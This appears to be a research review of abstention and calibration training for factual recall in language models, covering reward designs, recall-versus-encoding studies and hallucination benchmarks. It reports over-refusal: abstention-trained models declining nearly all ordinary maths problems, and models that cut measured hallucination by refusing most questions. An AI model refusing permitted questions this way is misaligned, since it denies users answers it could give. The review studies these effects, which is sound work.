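Abstention training can also make a model refuse tasks that have nothing to do with doubtful facts, as happened when Recall Rewrite led to refusals of ordinary requests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model solved 83.0% before fine-tuning. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. Ordinary SFT on the factual questions cut its accuracy to 16.3%, so fine-tuning itself did some of the damage. The model trained with TruthRL declined only 2.7% of the problems and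 solved 84.6%.

The grader also affects how often a model abstains. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers during training with a simple rule-based checker, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. A checker that is too strict could cause this by marking correct answers wrong. If it rejects half the right answers, a model that is right 80% of the time is rewarded as if it were right only 40% of the time, and learns to abstain.

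### Rewards for stated confidence

An alternative is to let the model answer every question but require it to state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR and use the reward

*r* = *C* − (*q* − *C*)²

*C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². A model therefore earns the most reward on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual probability of being right.

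For the transfer year, a model that states 40% confidence earns 0.4² = 0.16 on average. If it states 90%, the average falls to −0.09. The rewards so far compare as follows for this one case:

| Reward | Average for stating a year | For abstaining | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0 | State a year |
| 1 if right, otherwise −1 | −0.2 | −1 | State a year |
| 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | −0.2 | 0 | Abstain |
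| RLCR | 0.16 at 40% confidence, −0.2 at 100% | Not an option | State a year with 40% confidence |

The term for correctness is essential because, with only the Brier penalty, an answer with an honest 40% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong year with 0% confidence would earn 0. Even with that term, not every penalty for bad confidence estimates works. If Damani and colleagues had used a logarithmic penalty, the honest answer would earn 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, and the deliberately wrong one would again earn 0.

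The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model on HotpotQA, whose questions come with paragraphs of text. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed to answer. On questions of this kind, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 points after ordinary RL and 3 points after RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

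Across six other question sets, the gap averaged 40 points for the base model, 46 after ordinary RL and 21 after RLCR. These sets included obscure facts, mathematics and science, so the averages don't show how well RLCR works on half-known facts.

A user who wants to withhold doubtful answers needs confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. On the six new sets, RLCR scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The average probability of the answer's words, which requires no special training, reached 60%. On HotpotQA itself, word probability did slightly better than RLCR (72% against 69%). Training for confidence therefore seems to help most on new material, but a threshold on its scores would still withhold many right answers and let many wrong ones through.

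RLCR has one advantage over forced abstention on the transfer year. It keeps the 40% of answers that are right while warning the user that any answer could be wrong, but it does not make the model more likely to recall the year.

### When reasoning training removes abstention

Much current reinforcement learning rewards models for right answers to mathematics and coding problems but not for abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should abstain from answering. Some of these rest on false premises. Others lack essential information, such as one that asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

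The researchers compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered the rate of appropriate abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models sometimes invented the missing information, and often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. More time to reason improved accuracy on answerable questions, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

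Kirichenko and colleagues compared saved versions of an open model, Tülu 3, to find which training stages changed how often it abstained. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning raised abstention on most kinds of question, and the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, lowered it. A system prompt that described when to abstain restored some of the lost abstention. The judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so the benchmark is better suited to detecting large differences than small ones.

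Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the same effect in their own training runs. After RL on mathematics problems, four open models refused to answer between 0% and 16% of the questions in three unanswerable sets. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that lacked key information or were otherwise unsolvable, and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to these.

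On SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions, the refusal rate rose from 1% to 70% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 9% to 99% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 35%. Accuracy on answerable mathematics problems mostly fell by a few points, but it fell by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

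This shows that the training carries over from mathematics to factual questions, but only to those with no answer, such as where all aliens live. The reward gives 1 point for correctly answering an answerable question and 0 for declining to answer it. The question about the transfer year has an answer, so guessing would earn 0.4 points on average and abstaining would earn 0. A model can therefore learn to refuse every impossible question and still guess at every half-known fact. The questions in AbstentionBench mostly concern missing information, false premises or matters without an agreed answer, so its results provide little evidence about whether models guess at half-known facts.

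Experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that the reward causes the damage, not reinforcement learning itself. With the same training method and questions, the two-outcome reward eliminated abstention, while the three-outcome reward preserved it. Newer work indicates that developers can recover at least part of the loss. In 2026, Anthropic's automated researchers closed 39% of the gap on a group of uncertainty tests that included AbstentionBench.

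### Leaving out one detail

R-Tuning, TruthRL and RLCR all treat a response as one answer. This works for a question about a single year, but a biography may contain nine facts the model recalls reliably and one transfer year it recalls less reliably. The best response keeps the nine facts and either leaves out the year or marks it as uncertain.

A three-outcome reward for the whole biography handles this badly. Suppose the nine other facts are always right and the grader accepts a biography without the year as correct. The table compares one score for the whole text with separate scores of +1 for each right claim and −1 for each wrong one:

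| Response | Whole text, year right 40% of the time | Whole text, 90% | By claim, 40% | By claim, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography with the year | −0.2 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Biography without the year | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the whole text gets one score, the model does best to leave out the year unless it is certain of it, so training would also remove details that are right 90% of the time. Scoring each claim separately restores the 50% threshold for each detail, so the model states a year that is 90% likely to be right.

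Even with the right score, it is hard to isolate the detail responsible, because GRPO gives every word of a response the same advantage. Including a year that is right 40% of the time lowers a biography's expected score by only 0.2. If the biography also contains four claims that are each right 60% of the time, their combined score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2. Training therefore needs many samples to detect the small penalty for the year, whereas in a one-line answer the year alone determines the reward.

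Recall Rewrite and the factuality reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues operate on individual claims, but UNIT-ref comes closest to explicit abstention. Its lists of doubtful claims, however, separated false claims from true ones hardly better than chance. A better reward alone would not solve that problem, because the model also needs some internal sign that a particular detail, such as a year, is less reliable than the facts around it.

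## Studies of why models err on facts they partly know

When a model gives the wrong year for a footballer's transfer, its parameters may not encode the right year at all, or they may encode it in a way that the question doesn't bring out. Training for better recall can help only in the second case. The model's answer may also vary between several years or be the same wrong one every time, which affects whether abstention training can use any sign of uncertainty. Researchers have developed several ways to tell these cases apart, mostly by studying existing models, so the implications for retraining are largely inferred.

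### Encoding and recall in WikiProfile

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated encoding (whether a model stores a fact at all) from recall (whether it can produce the fact when asked). Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

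Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model receives the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it receives the same passage followed by a question about the bassist's name. Both imitate the text in which the fact probably appeared during pre-training.

Four questions test recall without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reversed questions ask which band Paterson formed with the others. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is worded as an ordinary user might ask it. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

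The model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the answers. The score for a question is

score = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

This leaves out abstentions and partly correct answers, which were rare. A fact counts as encoded if the score is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It counts as known if the score is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues tested recall both with and without "thinking", or step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They tested encoding only without thinking, because a model might otherwise work out a fact it had not stored. The combinations give five profiles:

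| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

The researchers tested 13 models and graded more than four million answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them, according to the paper's introduction (its results section gives 26% to 34%). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%.

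Smaller models more often failed to encode the facts. The Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of them, while the version with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. Recall did not improve to match this gain in storage, and recall failures became more common as the Gemma models grew, reaching 33% with thinking and 40% without.

The definitions account for part of the gap between encoding and recall, because a model needs to answer only one of two questions correctly for a fact to count as encoded, but all four for it to count as known. Suppose a model had an independent 92% chance of answering each question correctly. It would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.08²) but know only 72% (0.92⁴), even though the recall questions were no harder than the encoding questions. Results for the same fact are probably related, which would make this effect smaller. GPT-5 also failed on about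 17% of encoded facts when Calderon and colleagues counted only the direct questions, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap.

The encoding questions also come with a passage of about 100 words, which gives the model many more cues than a user normally would. The researchers excluded answers that a model could easily guess from the passage, but passing still shows only that the model can produce the fact with a lot of help.

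### Rare facts and reversed questions

If recall were equally difficult for all facts, developers could expect any general improvement to help evenly. In WikiProfile, the failures were concentrated on certain facts and questions. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the fifth of pages with the fewest views with facts from the fifth with the most. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the first group and 99.5% of the second, a difference of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, the difference in recall was about 21 points:

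| Encoded facts | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, most-viewed pages | 84.6% | about 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, least-viewed pages | 63.3% | about 83% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74% | about 93% |

A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to say what B is, a problem called the reversal curse. One explanation is that the model learns the connection in only one direction. The multiple-choice results count against this, because reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could pick Love and Money from a list more reliably than they could name it. Multiple choice is easier in general because a model can rule out some of the four options, but this applies to direct questions too.

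All the facts in WikiProfile come from Wikipedia. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in pre-training, and other websites copy it widely, so even its least-viewed pages may appear many times in the training text. WikiProfile therefore doesn't show that models encode the rarely stated facts that Kalai and Vempala's theory is about.

### How thinking recovers a stored fact

Thinking let models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only about 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues favor the explanation that thinking helps a model reach a fact it already stores. They rejected the possibility that thinking in these models only makes answers more varied, so that a right one turns up by chance, because answers to the same question became more consistently correct. They also think it unlikely that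 the models deduced the answers, since a question such as where Oasis first performed requires no chain of reasoning.

The difference between the profiles matters a good deal for retraining. Calderon and colleagues argue that encoding failures call for a larger model or more pre-training data, whereas later training might correct recall failures. When models think before answering, they get many questions right that they miss when answering directly, so a developer could perhaps use reinforcement learning to train a model to give those right answers without thinking first. The researchers did not try this. They suggest adding question-and-answer pairs to pre-training as another option.

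Training a model to abstain on any fact it can't recall directly would also teach it to withhold facts it stores. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, these stored facts would make up most of the WikiProfile facts they fail to recall without thinking.

### Confabulations and semantic illusions

WikiProfile needs the source text to test encoding, but Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test that requires only the question. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model doesn't express uncertainty. They then check whether the model can answer the same question correctly when they vary the wording, the instructions and the randomness of its answers without adding information.

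If any of these variations produces the right answer, the researchers call the original error a semantic illusion, after a psychological experiment in which people readily answered "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they knew it was Noah. If no variation produces the right answer, they call the error a confabulation when the model never expresses uncertainty, and classify the response as expressed uncertainty when it does so at least once.

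Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. With ten variations of each question, the wrong answers divided as follows:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With an added invitation to say "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The definitions produce much of the pattern in the table, where the invitation seems to turn nearly all confabulations into admissions of uncertainty and leave semantic illusions unchanged. An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers the question correctly under any condition, even if it says "I don't know" under all the others, so the invitation can't move a question out of that group. A single admission of uncertainty is enough to move a question out of the confabulation group. The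 table therefore doesn't show how often the models would decline either kind of question in normal use.

The share of semantic illusions may overstate how much the models know. A model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt has a 40% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. But at the median, Gemma answered these questions correctly on 17% of the 30 paraphrases and Llama on 13%, or about five and four paraphrases respectively, which is more than a single lucky guess. The researchers also checked that the paraphrases didn't give away the right answer. Many semantic illusions are probably among the weaker half-known facts.

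These results are compatible with WikiProfile, in which Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance between Wikipedia-like and natural wording. Changing the wording can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right without changing the average.

Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Under answer-only instructions, the seven that rely on some measure of uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, so even these often failed to provide the missing fact. The methods had no access to the other phrasings used to define the two types of error, so the difference doesn't simply follow from the definition. It supports the idea that correcting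 some errors requires improving the model's access to a fact it has already stored, while correcting others requires supplying the fact.

The same distinction could help developers choose training questions. If a model answers a question correctly in 15% of attempts across different phrasings, there is a 73% chance that at least one of eight attempts will be right, which gives reinforcement learning an answer to reward. If the model's answer is a confabulation, none of the eight would be right, unless the researchers had tried too few phrasings to find one that works. Because of that possibility, Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of facts a model can't recall.

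### Transient and stubborn hallucinations

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) divides factual errors into transient hallucinations, where repeated attempts produce different answers, and stubborn ones, where the model keeps returning to the same false answer with high confidence. Paraphrasing shows whether a model can produce the right answer, but it doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. When Becker and colleagues tested a Qwen model, it gave 27% for dark matter in all ten of its answers, which fits the description of a stubborn hallucination.

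A developer can find transient hallucinations by sampling several answers and measuring how much they disagree. This doesn't find stubborn ones, because the model's wrong answers agree with each other as much as its correct answers do. Liew and colleagues therefore look for a difference inside the model. They hypothesise that a true fact survives small disturbances because many different contexts in the training text support it, whereas a stubborn error depends on a narrow memorised pattern.

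Their method first computes a gradient for the model's answer, which describes how the parameters in the last block of layers would have to change to make that answer more probable. It then adds a small amount of random noise to the numerical representation of the question and computes the gradient again:

score = length of the original gradient × (1 − cosine similarity of the two gradients)

A high score suggests an error. Suppose the original gradient has a length of 2. If the noise barely changes its direction, giving a similarity of 0.95, the score is 0.1. If the noisy gradient is at right angles to the original, the similarity is 0 and the score is 2.

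To test this on stubborn errors, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where the answers agreed. They then measured how often the method scored a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. It did so 70% to 78% of the time for two Llama models on three question sets, compared with 50% by chance. The method beat the best alternative by about 12 points on SQuAD, but only by 0.5 to 2.7 points on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Stubborn errors therefore seem to leave some trace inside the model, but a threshold based on it would still misjudge many answers.

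For this comparison, the researchers labelled answers by how close their meaning was to a reference answer. This method may count an answer as correct even if it gives the wrong year or a neighbouring town, so the result provides little evidence about subtle errors.

Liew and colleagues also warn that the method may flag rare but true facts, since a model may have memorised them from only a few sources. They consider such caution desirable where mistakes are harmful, but it would be a serious drawback for retraining. A developer who used the score to decide which claims to remove from the training data, or which answers to penalise, could teach the model to omit the rare facts it gets right.

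### Confident errors about known facts

Liew and colleagues don't ask whether a model that repeats a false answer could give the right one in another setting. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) examine knowledge and certainty together. They first collect six answers to each question, one greedy and five sampled. They count a fact as known if all six are right and unknown if all six are wrong. They set aside the 3% to 5% of questions with a mix of right and wrong answers.

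That share is far smaller than the two-fifths that Gekhman and colleagues put in the middle levels using SLiCK, which tests the model on each question many more times. Some facts that *HACK* counts as known would probably be MaybeKnown under that stricter test.

The researchers then asked about the known facts in other ways. Some prompts imitated ordinary requests for help, some contained spelling mistakes or described a weak student, and some demanded accuracy. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers about known facts were wrong. One Llama model named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the first test but the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". A Mistral model first placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, then in the Pacific.

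Both are subtle factual errors, and among the clearest cases of errors that don't come from missing knowledge. Simhi and colleagues did not count how many of the other errors were near misses.

To check their division into known and unknown facts, they used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers, without retraining it. They calculated the average difference between its activity for right and wrong answers and added a multiple of that difference:

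new activity = old activity + α × (average for right answers − average for wrong answers)

Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors about known facts and 5% to 7% of errors about unknown ones. This supports distinguishing the two kinds of error, but steering left most errors about known facts uncorrected.

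The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first word, its lead over the next most probable word, and how much sampled answers differed in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors about known facts fell on the certain side of the threshold. Combining the highest rates gives a confident error on roughly 6% of known facts, but most models and question sets had much lower rates.

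These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, Mistral's confident errors under two different kinds of prompt overlapped by 41% on average when researchers measured confidence by word probability, compared with 14% for random groups of its errors. Different models mostly made different errors about facts they both knew, so a training set built from one model's mistakes may be of little use for another.

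An earlier experiment, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), found a similar share of confident errors, 10% to 40%, using only two alternative prompts, one of which imitated a child asking for help with a school project. It also tested methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low, but all of them left a substantial share of the errors in place. Preventing more errors would have required withholding more correct answers, because many of those also had low certainty.

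Both papers also compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the tuned model's errors had at least 0.9. This is evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can make errors look more certain. However, confident errors did not always become more common relative to right answers. With a new threshold for each model, their share rose from 17.6% to 22.4% on TriviaQA but fell from 39.6% to 28.7% on Natural Questions.

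In *HACK*, probes trained on the model's internal activity came closest to detecting confident errors. Increasing the share of confident errors in their training data improved detection further, by 1% to 5% over existing methods. As with the gradient method, the model's internal activity appears to contain some information about the error that is missing from its stated answer and word probabilities.

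### How the three divisions overlap

The three pairs of terms cover much of the same ground, but they come from different tests.

| Study | Division | Test | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Confabulation or semantic illusion | Does any other phrasing or setting produce the right answer? | 36% and 62% of wrong answers |
| Liew and colleagues | Transient or stubborn hallucination | Do five sampled answers agree? | 70–78% success in ranking consistent wrong answers above right ones |
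| Simhi and colleagues | Error about a known or unknown fact, with high or low certainty | Did the model get all six first answers right, and is its certainty above a threshold? | Errors on 4–14% of known facts, 9–43% of them confident |

Errors about known facts in *HACK* resemble semantic illusions, since in both cases the model gives the right answer in one setting and the wrong one in another. But to count a fact as known, Simhi and colleagues require six right answers out of six, while Kim and colleagues require only one from a wider range of attempts. Semantic illusions therefore include many errors about facts that the model barely knows.

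How stubbornly a model repeats an error doesn't show whether it has stored the correct fact. It may repeat 1987 as the year of a transfer because it never stored the correct year, 1986, or because the wording of the prompt always leads it to the wrong year. A model may also vary its answers even when it stores the right answer, although Liew and colleagues attribute transient hallucinations to a lack of knowledge. Confabulations don't prove that knowledge is missing either, because a longer passage like those in WikiProfile might still elicit the fact.

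### Features that mark a familiar name

In these tests, researchers infer what a model knows from its answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a direct sign of familiarity inside Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

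The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they then calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Across all four categories, some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones. One feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while its counterpart for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

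Ferrando and colleagues also showed that these features influence whether the chat version of the model refuses to answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers removed the feature's influence from the model's parameters, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, an invented player, where it had previously refused to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

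The researchers had found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, before chat training taught it to refuse. They take the result as evidence that fine-tuning uses a distinction already present in the base model. This would help explain why abstention training transfers so well to invented animals and people, as in the R-Tuning experiments.

The distinction may be much less useful for wrong details about real people. Ferrando and colleagues count a footballer as known if the model gets his club and nationality right, even if it has no information about his transfer year. A feature that marks his name as familiar could then make the model less likely to refuse and more likely to guess. This is an inference, since they left out names if the model got only one fact right and did not test familiar names with unfamiliar details. They also found features that seem to represent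 uncertainty and help predict wrong answers, so familiarity with the name is probably not the only information available.

### What each kind of error would require of retraining

*HACK* distinguishes four combinations of knowledge and certainty. For a transfer that took place in 1986, they look like this:

| | The model gives 1987 with high certainty | The model gives 1987 with low certainty |
|---|---|---|
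| It can give 1986 in another setting | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| It gives 1986 in no setting tested | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Abstention training is most likely to help with informed hedging, because the model has no correct answer to lose by abstaining and its uncertainty gives the training a signal to use. An unfamiliar name may be another signal. The direct tests of TruthRL are consistent with this, since it mostly abstained on questions that almost no method could answer.

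Abstention can also prevent errors of hesitation, but the model then withholds some right answers too. Better recall would be more useful for these errors, whether it comes from practice on half-known facts, reinforcement learning or more thinking before the model answers. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment directly supports practice on half-known facts, although Kaplan and colleagues' margin formula suggests that a model also loses these facts more easily when it learns new ones.

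Uninformed guesses and certainty misalignment are the hardest cases for abstention because the model's outputs show little sign of error. The effect of retraining on these cases depends heavily on how a developer labels the training examples. R-Tuning-U would accept a wrong year if the model gave it consistently, whereas reinforcement learning with a correct reference answer would penalise it. But to avoid similar errors on new questions, the model would have to use some internal difference between its confident errors and its knowledge. The probes and gradient scores suggest that such a difference exists, but not that training can make the model use it.

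If an answer is an uninformed guess, successful training could at most make the model abstain, unless developers also supplied the missing fact. A misaligned answer could in principle become correct, as when the Llama model named the polar bear under one prompt and the Arctic fox under another. Nobody in these studies retrained a model against hallucination and counted the four kinds of error before and after, so it is unknown how many such answers retraining would correct.

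## Measurements of released models

Most of the retraining experiments used small open models. Benchmarks and developers' reports cover the much larger models that people use every day. But these sources compare finished products that differ in many ways at once, and they usually count errors without recording how small the errors were or how well the model had learned the facts.

### SimpleQA and its corrected version

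SimpleQA, which several of the earlier experiments used, contains 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, leaves open whether a model that improves on such questions also improves in long answers. Yuan and colleagues found that improvement in long answers does not always carry over to short questions, since training on biographies lowered accuracy on short questions.

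Some of SimpleQA's reference answers, an estimated 3%, are wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a filtered and corrected set of 1,000 questions for testing models without tools, so that the score reflects what their parameters store. With web search, models nearly solve the original test. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search.

### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

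Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a harder benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were difficult for current models. The tested models answer each question once, without tools, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

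A grading model sorts the answers into *c* correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect ones, and counts *a* abstentions. The benchmark has three main measures:

accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

This hallucination rate is not the error rate among answers. Its denominator includes every question the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, and its developer halves its wrong answers in three different ways:

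| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Error rate among answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 360 | 240 | 60.0% | 47.4% | 4 |
| Corrects 180 wrong answers | 580 | 180 | 240 | 42.9% | 23.7% | 40 |
| Declines 180 it would get wrong | 400 | 180 | 420 | 30.0% | 31.0% | 22 |
| Declines half its answers at random | 200 | 180 | 620 | 22.5% | 47.4% | 2 |

The model that declines at random has the lowest hallucination rate, although its answers are no more reliable than before. The model that corrects its errors has the highest rate of the three retrained versions, because correcting an error removes the question from both the numerator and the denominator, whereas abstaining removes it only from the numerator. The index ranks the three versions more sensibly, but a model that refuses every question scores 0, which would have placed fourth among the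 36 models in the original test.

The same thing happens with real models. Jackson and colleagues' published figures make it possible to calculate approximate error rates for the models they discuss, leaving out partly correct answers:

| Model, November 2025 | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
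| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of these four models but also the least reliable answers. It declined most questions, and when it did answer, it was wrong more often than right. By September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates that it has only about a billion parameters. A model that small is unlikely to know many of these facts, so it almost certainly got this rate by declining to answer.

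The hallucination rate can also stay the same while errors fall. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, so it answered about 41% wrongly (88% of the remaining 47%). No model in the original test scored above 39%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have answered at least 54% wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro's share of wrong answers was therefore at least 12 percentage points lower, apparently because it had learned more facts, though it was just as likely to guess when it lacked the answer.

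Changing the denominator can reverse a ranking. Anand, in a compilation of developers' figures for the vendor AIMon, lists SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, had 62.5% accuracy and a 37.1% hallucination rate. The main GPT-5 model, from August 2025, had 46% accuracy and a 47% hallucination rate. If both figures are shares of all questions, as their sums suggest, GPT-5 gave more wrong answers and fewer right ones. AA-Omniscience's formula, which divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, would then give GPT-4.5 a hallucination rate of 99% (37.1/37.5) and GPT-5 a lower rate of 87% (47/54).

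### Near misses in AA-Omniscience

The grade for partly correct answers applies to answers that are accurate but have the wrong level of detail, so it does not capture subtle errors. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct value is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" counts as partly correct, and "28.0" counts as incorrect. The grading instructions require a number to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so "24.9" should also count as incorrect.

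In another of the grader's examples, an answer that puts an Arkansas farm in Polk County instead of Faulkner County is graded incorrect. Like most short-answer tests, the benchmark counts small errors but doesn't separate them from large ones.

One example in the instructions also contradicts the rule about significant figures. According to the example, the grader should accept a height of 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73, because the question has already specified the unit. This could lead the grader to accept other small numerical errors. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it agreed with human grading better than three alternatives did, but they don't report its accuracy on near misses.

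AA-Omniscience also can't identify the facts a model gets right only some of the time, since each model answers each question only once. Repeating the test hardly changes the overall index, but individual answers may switch between right and wrong.

### The leaderboard in autumn 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark, removing questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it, so comparing an old score with a new one doesn't show whether a model has improved.

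At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score (formerly called the index) of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

These figures are enough to work out roughly how Carbon and Fable 5.1 differ:

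| Model and setting | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |

Carbon gives about 17 percentage points fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1 and about nine points fewer right ones. Its higher net score therefore comes from declining more questions, not from recalling more facts. Carbon may be much better at identifying its doubtful answers, or Fable 5.1 may identify them equally well but give them more often. Risk–coverage curves for the two models could distinguish these explanations by showing whether Fable 5.1 would be as reliable as Carbon if it answered only the 63% of questions on which it was most confident.

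Argon is even more cautious. Its net score wasn't among the three highest, so it was at most 46. Since its hallucination rate was 4%, Argon answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google released Carbon two weeks after Argon. Carbon's share of correct answers was at least nine percentage points higher than Argon's, and its hallucination rate was nearly three times as high.

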